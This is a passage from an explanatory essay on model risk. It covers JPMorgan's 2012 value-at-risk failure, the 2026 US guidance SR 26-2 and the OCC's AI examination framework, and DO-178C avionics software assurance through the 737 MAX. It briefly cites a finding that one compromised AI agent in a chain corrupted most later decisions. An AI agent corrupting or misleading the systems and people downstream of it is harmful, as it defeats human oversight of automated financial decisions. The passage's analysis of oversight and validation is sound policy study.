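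In April, staff had another chance to discover the model's faults. The task force found that a spreadsheet error had left a one-day loss of about $400 million out of the VaR calculation. Staff corrected the error but treated it as a one-off and looked no further. When Dimon called the press reports about the trades a "tempest in a teapot" on April 13, the losses had passed $1 billion.

On May 10 he announced that the new model had been inadequate, and the bank returned to the old one. It also revised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The reviewers found the formula error after the bank had decided to drop the model. By April 2013 the bank was using at least its fourth VaR model for these positions since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*.

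It is unclear how much of the $6.2 billion loss a correct model would have prevented. Under the old model, the office would have stayed over its limit, and managers would have had to cut the positions or openly raise the limit again. That might have stopped the trading weeks earlier. But managers had already raised the limit once and were ignoring most of the other warnings, so they might have ignored a correct VaR figure too. The case is therefore better evidence of how model review can fail than of how much money good review saves.

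### What the supervisors caught

The OCC was the main supervisor of the investment office, because the office was investing the bank's deposits. The bank had told the OCC about the breached limit and the coming model change. The Senate subcommittee criticised the OCC for failing to investigate the breaches or question a model that cut the reported risk sharply. When regular data on the office stopped arriving, the OCC also failed to ask for it. Its supervisors learned from news stories on April 6 how large the trades were.

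Other regulators did no better. The Federal Reserve OIG (2014), the central bank's internal watchdog, found that the New York Fed had recognised risks in the investment office and planned examinations of it but never carried them out. The traders worked in London, yet US and UK regulators barely cooperated.

Supervisors took strong action after the bank had lost the money. In January 2013, the Federal Reserve and the OCC each ordered the bank to fix its controls. That autumn, JPMorgan settled with five regulators for about $1.02 billion: $300 million to the OCC, $200 million each to the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, about $220 million to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and $100 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. These penalties covered false valuations and other failures as well as the model, so nobody can say how much of the total was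 for the bad review. The board also halved Dimon's pay for 2012, to $11.5 million.

### A sound rule ignored, or a weak design?

One could argue that SR 11-7 was adequate and JPMorgan didn't follow it. The guidance told banks to compare models, check how they run in practice and keep a seriously deficient model out of use until they fixed it. Any of these steps might have exposed the problem. On this view, banks need more and better reviewers, with senior managers who back them. The bank's own reforms were mostly consistent with this view. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) lists improvements to model governance, along with board recommendations for more systematic reports on model approvals and clearer expectations about the independence and stature of risk staff.

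A more pessimistic view is that reviewers inside a bank will tend to give way when it matters most. A business unit usually presses hard only for a model it needs. To resist, the reviewers have to delay colleagues who have a deadline and may be more senior, all to prevent a loss that may never happen. Approving the model with conditions lets everyone avoid the argument, but if nobody has to prove the conditions have been met, the approval is in effect unconditional.

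The OCC's examiners didn't work for the bank and gained nothing from a lower VaR, but they didn't question the new model either. Moving the review outside the bank would have removed the pressure on reviewers, but it wouldn't have ensured that anybody looked closely. We also can't tell from one disaster how often internal review works, because when reviewers block a bad model, there is no loss for the Senate to investigate.

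Still, the pessimists explain the failed condition better. The reviewers had found and recorded a real weakness, but the bank used the model anyway. More skill would not have helped much at that point. The bank needed a rule that kept the old model in place until someone outside the investment office confirmed that the automation was finished.

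## How US bank regulators changed the guidance for AI in 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued SR 26-2, which replaced the guidance that JPMorgan's reviewers failed to follow in 2012. The new guidance is 12 pages long, down from 21, and gives banks more freedom to decide which models they review and how. It does not cover generative AI, which produces text, code or images, or agentic AI, which takes actions. In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing those systems, but told banks that the framework created no new expectations.

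### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The table compares the two texts and draws partly on *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026).

| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | Only complex methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory |
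| Size of bank | No threshold from the Federal Reserve or OCC | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice, including on pay | "Sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
| The board's job | Approve model policies and review them annually | No specific duties, only clear roles and accountability |
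| Documentation | Detailed enough for a stranger to follow | "Adequate" |
| Losing a vendor's model | Have a contingency plan | No explicit mention |
| Ignoring the guidance | Unclear, because the text referred to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

The new definition excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model ran in Excel but would still count as a model, because it used statistics. However, the agencies dropped their earlier warning about spreadsheets that users build themselves, and now mention spreadsheets only as a place where banks will find simple arithmetic.

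A bank below the $30 billion threshold may still need the guidance if it relies on many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the threshold is the same one the OCC uses to separate community banks from larger ones.

Banks above the threshold can concentrate on the models that matter most. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies define a model's *materiality* by its purpose and its exposure, which is how much the bank's decisions depend on its output. A model that sets capital for a large loan portfolio is material on both counts. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may need to do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. This is sensible, but the bank itself decides which models are material, and the unit that wants to use a model has a reason to call it immaterial.

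The agencies kept effective challenge but removed most of the advice on how to achieve it, such as tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. They also removed the warning that users rarely object to errors that favour them, and now mention users only as a helpful source of questions and feedback.

Both the old and new guidance let a bank use a model before validation is complete if the bank tells the people affected and adds controls. The Federal Reserve and OCC now give "an urgent business need" as an example of when this might be necessary. That change looks unfortunate in light of the JPMorgan case, because the bank's investment office could have claimed such a need in January 2012. The new guidance also drops the instruction to keep a seriously deficient model out of use until it is fixed.

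Departing from the guidance is not by itself grounds for criticism, so an examiner who finds that a bank skipped a validation has to argue that the bank's conduct is unlawful or unsafe. That takes more knowledge of the model than noticing a missing report. The change could improve supervision if examiners do the extra work, but it could also lead them to object less often.

### What happened to understanding

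The 2026 guidance drops the demand for documentation that someone unfamiliar with the model could follow. The agencies now describe documentation mainly as helping to keep operations running, track recommendations and fix problems. A log of approvals and changes would serve those purposes quite well, but a newcomer could read all of it without learning why the model works.

The agencies also relaxed the review of conceptual soundness. Validators should still assess a model's design, assumptions and data. But the Federal Reserve and OCC now accept that evaluating the underlying theory may be important only for some models, and that "interpretability measures" or benchmarking may be more practical for others.

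They don't define interpretability measures. A common kind divides a prediction among the inputs that led to it. Suppose a neural network puts the average applicant's chance of default at 4%. For one particular applicant, the estimate is 7% if the network uses only her recent job loss, 6% if it uses only her heavy debts, and 12% if it uses both. The *Shapley* method averages the effect of adding each fact first and adding it second:

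job loss = ½ × [(7 − 4) + (12 − 6)] = 4.5 percentage points

debts = ½ × [(6 − 4) + (12 − 7)] = 3.5 percentage points

The two contributions add up to 8 points, the whole gap between 4% and 12%. A validator who runs this calculation on thousands of applicants can discover that the model depends heavily on something it shouldn't, such as a postcode. But the job loss alone adds 3 points and the debts alone add 2, so the remaining 3 come from the combination. The method splits those 3 points evenly between the two facts, which hides the interaction from the validator. The calculation is also no evidence that the same pattern would hold in a recession.

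Measures like this are therefore a weak substitute for knowing why a model should work. But nobody can review the theory behind a neural network's weights if there isn't one, and strictly requiring a theory would have encouraged developers to invent an explanation afterwards. Accepting weaker evidence is more honest, as long as the bank also treats the model more cautiously. The agencies recognise that complexity increases a model's inherent risk, but they don't require extra safeguards when a bank can't explain how a model works.

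The 2026 guidance kept more of the earlier expectations about knowing a model's purpose and limits. Development should still begin with a clear statement of purpose, and the agencies write that effective use depends on a clear understanding of a model's limitations. They also expect a bank to understand the models it buys, including their design and the data behind them, while acknowledging that the vendor may withhold the code.

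### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models in a footnote. The only reason they give is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", and they leave banks to choose controls for them under their general risk management and governance practices. Other kinds of AI remain in scope. SR 26-2 therefore covers a neural network that estimates the risk of default, but not a chatbot that answers customers' questions or an agent that moves money.

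This line has little to do with how well people understand each system, since the neural network and the chatbot both run on learned weights. Oddly, it also means that if a coding agent writes a bank's new default model, the guidance covers the finished model but not the agent. The bank should still document the key modelling choices, but the agencies don't discuss what a validator should do if no employee made those choices.

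One reasonable argument for the exclusion is that the technology changes too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) discusses this argument but adds that banks still have to face the risks. Another is that the older methods fit these systems badly. A bank can compare a predicted default rate with the actual one, but it has no such number to check when a chatbot drafts a letter. Even American Banker's mostly critical opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that rigidly applying SR 11-7 to language models was slowing careful deployment. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance as making room for responsible innovation.

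The opinion piece objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it. It is particularly concerned about agents that work in a chain, where each uses the previous one's output. Suppose ten agents each do their own step correctly 98% of the time. If their errors are independent and no agent corrects another's, the chance that the whole chain gets everything right is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

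So about 18% of cases contain a mistake, even though every agent would do well if tested separately. American Banker also cites a finding by Galileo AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. That result must depend heavily on how the testers connected the agents, but the general worry is sound. SR 26-2 tells banks to consider how models interact, but it doesn't apply that advice to the systems most likely to run in chains.

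State attorneys general have asked Congress to move away from the federal agencies' approach of excluding agentic AI from their guidance, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

The agencies' stated reason, rapid change, is not very convincing. It is a good argument against detailed rules, but SR 26-2 contains hardly any. It consists of general principles that no bank has to follow. Most of them, such as having a clear purpose and an independent critic, would make as much sense for an agent as for a credit model. The better defence is that examiners had turned the old principles into routine demands, and might have done so again with a technology few of them knew well.

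### Questions without guidance

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, the OCC said they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and banks' use of AI, including the kinds the guidance excludes. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still listed the request as planned in July, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December.

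Even so, the Federal Reserve and the OCC now raise AI in every routine bank examination, mostly to find out what banks are doing with it, according to Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that by October three leading US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

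State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have moved a little further. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and risk tiers they may use. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some usable tools, even without federal rules.

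### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

On November 4, 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence*, a framework to help its examiners evaluate the AI that banks use in ordinary business. The name is misleading because AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a machine far more capable than people. The OCC took the term "Super Intelligence" from an executive order published in October, and uses it for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so even a fairly simple program can count.

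The framework has sixteen components, which cover topics including permitted use, testing and cybersecurity. The OCC considers it most applicable to generative and agentic systems because SR 26-2 already addresses the rest.

Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a system by those consequences, how much agency it has transferred to the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. This is a better way to sort systems than the definition in SR 26-2, the April guidance, which requires a model to be complex and leaves out much rule-based software. The simple agent could fall outside that definition and still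 rank as high-risk under the November principle.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors that a bank may weigh, including whether it can reverse an action, how many permissions the system has and how explainable the system is. Because explainability is one factor among several, a bank that can't explain an agent might restrict what the agent may do.

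The framework distinguishes a *human in the loop*, who reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect, from a *human on the loop*, who monitors the system while it works and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

The choice between approving payments in advance and monitoring them depends partly on volume. If an agent proposes 2,000 payments a day and one employee has to approve them all in eight hours, the employee has 14.4 seconds for each. The employee will then approve most of them without thinking, whatever the procedure requires. Monitoring might work better, because the employee could look for unusual patterns and investigate a few payments properly. But it only helps if the employee can stop a bad payment in time or get the money back. For a few large, irreversible transfers, approval in advance is much safer.

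Neither arrangement requires the person to know how the system works. An approver needs to recognise a bad payment and a monitor needs to recognise a bad pattern, and both depend on knowing the task. The OCC's staff, for example, prepared the framework with the help of AI, and according to a footnote, a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. That makes clear who is responsible for the text. It's a sensible standard for a document that a knowledgeable person can read and correct, but it would be much weaker for a system whose faults can't be found by reading.

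The OCC thinks more consequential uses may warrant more independent validation. It lists internal audit and independent challenge among the ways to get evidence that controls still work. The principles of model risk management may also be instructive, but Morrison Foerster notes that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work for systems that give different answers to the same question or that a vendor updates continuously. Such updates seriously complicate validation because the bank may be using a different model from the one it tested.

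Little of this is binding. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the document even to assess themselves, and that examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks will probably read it closely anyway, because it shows what an examiner may ask. The OCC also plans to revise it regularly as the technology changes. The agencies could have taken the same approach to these systems in April.

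### Britain, Canada and the Bank for International Settlements

Supervisors elsewhere have kept opaque AI within their ordinary model rules. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital, and its definition of a model includes methods whose outputs are not numbers. A bank may use a model that it can't fully explain. But when it grades the model's complexity, it may consider how interpretable, explainable and transparent the model is, and a higher grade should bring closer scrutiny. The safeguards include independent validation, adjustments to the model's output and restrictions on its use. A named senior manager is responsible for the bank's overall management of model risk.

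Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. It doesn't ban unexplained models either. Institutions are to rate each model's risk, based on factors such as complexity and autonomy, and apply stronger controls to riskier models throughout their use. Canadian and US regulators faced the same fast-changing technology, so the speed of change alone did not force the US agencies to leave it out of their guidance.

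The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has addressed unexplained models most directly. In *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from its Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues observe that many existing rules never mention explainability but assume it, because they require documentation, validation and independent review. Banks would struggle to meet those requirements with complex AI models. The paper suggests that supervisors may have to accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided that banks assess the risks and add adequate safeguards. This proposal is addressed to supervisors and does not bind banks.

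For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, the paper suggests limiting complex AI to certain types of risk, or applying an *output floor*, which stops the model's result from falling too far below that of a simpler method. If JPMorgan had set a floor at 70% of its old model's figure in January 2012, the investment office's reported value-at-risk could have fallen from $132 million to about $92 million, but not to $66 million. The floor would have worked even if nobody had found the mistake in the spreadsheet, as long as the bank had a second method it had good reason to trust.

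## How avionics software is traced from requirement to code

An output floor limits the harm a bank can suffer from a model its staff don't fully understand. Aviation authorities require more for software that helps fly an airliner. Developers of all but the least critical programs must trace each piece of code to a written requirement, so that somebody can explain why every line is there.

Most developers trace avionics software from requirement to code by following DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. It was a modest update of DO-178B, from 1992, so evidence about the older version is still relevant to the current one. The method seems very good at catching mistakes in code but is much weaker at catching mistakes in the requirements, as the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed.

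### How the severity of a failure sets the software level

Safety engineers first work out what would happen to an aircraft if one of its functions failed. A function also fails if it acts wrongly or at the wrong time, which is often more serious than losing the function altogether (Rushby, 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*). The worst possible effect determines the *software level*, which determines how much evidence the developer has to produce. The counts below come from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software.

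| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | More often than that | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | No limit | 0 | 0 |

An *objective* is a result the developer must demonstrate, such as that the software's requirements are accurate and consistent. Independence means that someone other than the person who produced an item must check it. Some published counts of the independent checks are three lower at every level from A to D, so the increases between levels are the same.

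The billion-hour figure comes from a rough calculation that Rushby explains. Suppose an aircraft type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 10 critical systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in 10 ways, there are 100 possible catastrophes to guard against. At one in a billion per hour for each, the expected number over the life of the whole fleet is

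10,000,000 × 100 × (1 / 1,000,000,000) = 1

Nobody can confirm such a low rate by testing. If a system runs for N hours without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/N per hour. Showing a rate below one in a billion per hour would therefore take about three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 1,000 years. So the authorities ask for evidence about how people specified, wrote and checked the software.

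In *Explicate ’78*, a study for the FAA, NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C. They found that a Level D developer has to show that the software's main requirements agree with the system's, and that the finished program meets them. The developer doesn't have to show that anybody reviewed the source code. From Level C upwards, developers also need detailed design requirements and evidence that the code follows them. Level B adds seven objectives and many more independent checks. Level A adds two more objectives, both about how thoroughly the tests cover the code.

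Evidence of how software behaves is enough when its failure would be a nuisance, but when a failure could seriously reduce safety, the developer must also produce evidence of how the software works internally. This is a sensible way to allocate effort, but it depends on somebody having judged the severity correctly. Holloway and Graydon point out that this judgement comes from a separate safety assessment, and that critical errors are more likely to get through if it is too optimistic.

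### From a requirement down to the code

Take the landing-gear warning described earlier, with one more condition added. Its chain of documents might look like this.

| Link | Invented example |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The aircraft shall warn the pilots if they are about to land with the gear up. |
| High-level requirement | The software shall turn on the warning when the gear is not locked down and either the height is below 500 feet or the flaps are set for landing. |
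| Low-level requirement | Every 100 milliseconds, set gear_warning to true if gear_locked is false and either height_ft is below 500 or flap_deg is at least 30. Otherwise set it to false. |
| Source code | `gear_warning := not gear_locked and (height_ft < 500 or flap_deg >= 30);` |
| Test | With the gear up and the flaps retracted, set the height to 499 feet and expect a warning, then to 500 feet and expect none. |

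According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, high-level requirements define what the software must accomplish, while low-level requirements describe its structure, interfaces and algorithms. Somebody decides what detail to add at each step, such as the 500-foot figure in the high-level requirement, or the definition of "set for landing" as 30 degrees of flap in the low-level one. A reviewer has to judge whether each decision is a fair interpretation of the requirement above it, which takes some knowledge of both aircraft and software.

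Testers also write the tests from the requirements. If the programmer had typed `<= 500` by mistake, a tester who worked from the code might have written a test that expects a warning at exactly 500 feet, and the program would have passed. A tester who worked from the requirement would expect no warning at that height and would find the error. Developers also have to test *robustness*, the program's response to abnormal inputs, such as an altimeter reading of minus 3,000 feet.

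Some design decisions don't trace to a higher-level requirement. Suppose the altimeter occasionally produces one wild reading, so a designer has the software use the middle value of the last five readings. During a steady descent, this value is two readings old, so the warning comes 0.2 seconds late. No system requirement specified this filter. DO-178C calls such an addition a *derived requirement*, which is confusing because it isn't derived from a higher one. Holloway and Graydon report that some members of the committee behind the standard tried and failed to change the term.

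Derived requirements must go back to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system, because the designer may not know whether 0.2 seconds matters to a pilot, and the safety engineers may not know that the filter exists.

### From the code back up to a requirement

The links also have to work in reverse. Suppose a reviewer reading the warning program finds this line:

`if maintenance_mode then gear_warning := false; end if;`

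No requirement covers a maintenance mode. The line may be useful, because mechanics need to silence the warning while they work on the gear in a hangar. In that case, somebody has to write the missing requirement, probably specifying that the mode works only on the ground, and send it for a safety review. The programmer then changes the code to match, and the testers test it.

Alternatively, the line may be left over from an old version of the program. The developer must then remove it and check whether anything else relied on it. The line could also belong to another aircraft model that shares the same software. This *deactivated code* may stay if the developer shows that it can't run by accident on this model.

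Developers must also remove *dead code*, code that they believe a mistake in the program has made unreachable. Rushby explains that such code sometimes turns out to be reachable, and it can run if the aircraft enters a state that nobody anticipated.

This kind of review would have given JPMorgan a good chance of catching its spreadsheet error, because a reviewer comparing the formula with a written requirement would only have needed to notice that the formula divided by a sum instead of an average.

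However, a link between a requirement and a line of code is only somebody's claim that the two belong together. A team in a hurry can write the code first and then write low-level requirements that paraphrase it. Every line will then have a requirement, though nobody will have asked whether the line should exist. The records may look much like those of a team that did the work properly.

The requirements can also be incomplete. DO-178C lists completeness among the qualities its documents should have, but Holloway and Graydon found no objective that directly requires developers to show that their requirements are complete. Tracing code back to the requirements can reveal a line that no requirement calls for, but it can't reveal a danger missing from both.

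### Structural coverage

Reviewers can overlook things, so developers also measure how much of the code their tests exercise, which is called *structural coverage*. At Level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. Level B adds *decision coverage*, which requires every decision to come out true at least once and false at least once.

The gear warning depends on three conditions: whether the gear is not locked down (A), the height is below 500 feet (B), and the flaps are set for landing (C). The software should sound the warning when

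A and (B or C)

Two tests are enough for decision coverage, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. But suppose the programmer forgot about the flaps and wrote "A and B". That program would pass both tests, yet it would not warn pilots at 800 feet who had set the flaps for landing but forgotten to lower the gear.

Level A therefore requires *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition independently and correctly affects the outcome, as defined in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994). Four tests can show this for the gear warning.

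| Test | A: gear not locked down | B: below 500 feet | C: flaps set for landing | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | True |
| FTF | False | True | False | False |
| TFF | True | False | False | False |
| TFT | True | False | True | True |

TTF and FTF differ only in the position of the gear, so the change in the warning between them shows that the gear affects it independently. TTF and TFF show the same for height, and TFT and TFF show it for the flaps. The faulty program that ignored the flaps would now fail, because it would give no warning in TFT.

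Testing every combination of three conditions takes eight tests, and each extra condition doubles that number. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests. NASA's software engineering handbook recommends MC/DC where running every combination is impractical.

Running fewer tests can let errors through. Suppose the programmer misread "either ... or" and wrote code that warns when the aircraft is low or the flaps are set, but not both. That program gives the right answer in all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on it. But it gives no warning when the gear is up, the flaps are set and the aircraft is below 500 feet, which is when the pilots most need one. A sensible tester working from the requirement would try that case anyway, but full MC/DC doesn't guarantee that they will.

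Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, report a survey in which many developers considered the requirement difficult to meet and exorbitantly expensive. They partly blamed a lack of published information. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, set out a five-step method for checking a developer's claim without a coverage tool. Regulators can use it to test the evidence without relying on the developer's own software.

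### Why coverage makes people account for every line

The tests come from the requirements, and the coverage tool records which lines of code they run. If the reviewer had missed the line about maintenance mode, the tool would probably have caught it. No requirement mentions the mode, so no test switches it on, and the tool reports a line that never ran. Somebody then has to find out whether a test or a requirement is missing, or whether the code shouldn't be there.

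According to Rushby, using MC/DC in this way makes the tests thorough, exposes unreachable code, and forces developers to write very detailed requirements. Nobody could have derived the four tests if the requirement had been only "warn the pilots when appropriate".

Automatic test generation can defeat much of this. Some programs read source code and generate inputs that reach every part of it. Such a program would find `maintenance_mode`, create a test with it switched on, and report complete coverage, and nobody would learn that the line had no requirement. Rushby warns that an alternative method that provides only thorough testing could lose some of the standard's benefits. The difficulty is that DO-178B mostly didn't explain what each objective was for.

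Coverage also has to measure something people can interpret. A single test of a neural network may run every line of code but reveal almost nothing about the learned weights. At Level A, even ordinary programs need an extra check for machine code that a compiler adds and nobody can trace to the source code.

### Correct software that does the wrong thing

All of this verifies the software against its requirements, but doesn't show that the requirements are right. Holloway and Graydon call the dependence on good system requirements "foundational". DO-178C in effect requires developers to show that software is correct rather than that it is safe, which is reasonable only if somebody else has already put everything needed for safety into the requirements. If the requirements are dangerous, developers can follow the standard and still produce dangerous software.

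In 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, and two people died. To prevent the wing spoilers and reverse thrust from operating in flight, the designers had made them depend on signs that the aircraft was firmly on the ground, such as weight on both main wheels or fast-spinning wheels. The runway was wet and one side of the aircraft touched down first, so these conditions were not met for about nine seconds. During that time the software kept the spoilers and reverse thrust off, as its designers had specified, and the aircraft used up runway it needed to stop.

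*The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) reports that most of the incidents in one compendium of computer-related airline problems followed this pattern. Rushby goes further, saying that essentially all flight software failures come from bad requirements and none from programming errors. This could be read as a criticism of the standard or as a credit to it. If the code almost never departs from its requirements, the checks on the code are working, and the remaining accidents can be expected to come from the requirements, which those checks don't cover.

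Rushby suspects that the weak point is the handover from system requirements to software requirements. He suggests using mathematical tools to search system requirements for dangerous cases, much as engineers already do with software. He also recommends a separate *monitor*, a small program that checks for violations of a basic safety rule. If it raises an alarm, other systems ignore the main program's output. A monitor can be far simpler than the software it checks, so its developers have a better chance of getting it right.

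### Does the standard explain the safety record?

Avionics software had a strong safety record before the 737 MAX. In 2014, Daniels wrote that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software failure. Software had also prevented many accidents. Rushby credits improved ground-proximity warnings with largely eliminating crashes in which disoriented pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes had caused half of all aviation deaths.

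It is harder to say how much of this is due to DO-178B. Daniels found no public data on the defect rate of Level A software, on the differences between levels or on the benefit of any individual objective. He cites one finding, by Andy German, that automated analysis showed no significant difference in anomalies between Level A and Level B software. This casts some doubt on the standard's assumption that more evidence means fewer failures, though the analysis may have missed the faults that the extra work for Level A removes.

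Rushby lists several other possible explanations. Aviation investigators examine every accident and incident carefully, and the industry learns from them. Airliners resemble one another, and their designs change slowly. Relatively few companies build aircraft systems, and most have long experience and a strong safety culture. Aircraft makers used to supervise their suppliers closely. Rushby worried in 2011 that outsourcing was weakening some of these protections while the written standard stayed the same.

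He also made a rough estimate of the standard's contribution. It relies on the idea of *perfect* software, which would never cause a safety failure however long it ran. Perfect software can't fail in this sense, so

chance of failure ≤ chance that the software is imperfect × chance that it fails if imperfect

Looking at recent incidents, Rushby guessed that aircraft software might fail about once in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 100 times the catastrophic target. Manufacturers also test the whole aircraft extensively, and he thought this could plausibly bring the second factor below 10⁻³. That leaves about 10⁻⁴ for the first:

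10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

On these figures, the standard would justify believing that a Level A program has about a one in 10,000 chance of being imperfect. That is good, but far from one in a billion. Rushby admits to taking many shortcuts, and the inputs are partly guesswork. The calculation is still a useful reason not to give the standard all the credit, since much of it may belong to whole-aircraft testing. In *Scientific Certification*, he summed up the reasoning behind such standards as "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried."

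Holloway and Graydon report that the committee that wrote DO-178C generally agreed that nearly all its objectives were necessary, but agreed much less about why. From this, Daniels concludes that a company that drops an objective to save money might remove something that matters. He proposes an experiment in which one team would check an existing open-source program to Level D, while another would check it to Level C and then do the additional work for Levels B and A. Counting the defects found at each stage would show what the extra effort achieved.

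The standard probably deserves a good deal of credit for the rarity of coding errors in accident reports, since most of its objectives are meant to find them. The evidence that it is responsible for aviation's safety in general is much weaker.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Daniels (2020), in *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*, notes that both aircraft were less than four months old.

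In both accidents, false sensor readings activated a flight-control function called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots.

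The aircraft had two sensors that measured the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, and it activated only if the g-force was also high. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing dropped the g-force condition and increased the maximum movement per activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. A single faulty sensor could now trigger a movement of that size, and if the pilots corrected it, MCAS could activate again five seconds later.

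In *Correctness by Construction*, an email discussion among safety specialists, Daniels (2020) put these accidents in the same category as Warsaw. He saw no evidence that the software had failed to meet its requirements. Those requirements were unsafe. Daniels thought the engineers had apparently considered only a single activation, although repeated activations could push the stabiliser to its nose-down limit. A tester could have fed in a high reading from one sensor, watched the stabiliser move 2.5 degrees and correctly recorded a pass.

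*Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2020) instead explores the hypothesis that flawed software engineering played a critical role, and describes four possible flaws. But Bergstra and Burgess were outsiders reasoning from public statements. The disagreement is also partly about where software engineering begins, since someone who counts writing the requirements as software engineering can reasonably call MCAS a software failure.

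Boeing's eventual fix supports Daniels's interpretation because it changed what the software is supposed to do. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and can't overpower the pilots' controls. The US regulator cleared the aircraft to fly again after 20 months on the ground (Hampton and Daniels, 2021, *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?*).

### A severity rating that depended on the pilots

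US rules require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so MCAS's reliance on one sensor should have raised concern. But Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as only "major". It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within a few seconds, using a procedure they already knew.

That assumption mattered because a major failure ordinarily calls for Level C software and doesn't trigger the rule against single failures. In both accidents, the faulty sensor also set off other warnings, which the pilots had to deal with while the stabiliser kept moving. A contributor to *Correctness by Construction* said that a Level C rating may depend on a human recovery that proves unreliable. The contributor knew of no rule requiring anyone to use studies of how pilots actually perform to reassess the software level.

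A higher software level alone wouldn't have saved the aircraft, because Level A testing would have confirmed more thoroughly that MCAS did what Boeing had specified. But a catastrophic rating would have made relying on a single sensor unacceptable, which might have led Boeing to redesign the function.

### What the FAA and Boeing's delegates knew

The FAA has far too few staff to check everything itself, so it delegates much of the work to employees of the companies it regulates. Rushby, writing before the accidents, acknowledged that this might look like a conflict of interest, but he also saw an argument for it, because company engineers may know a system more intimately than an outside reviewer could. Bank supervisors faced the same trade-off with model developers.

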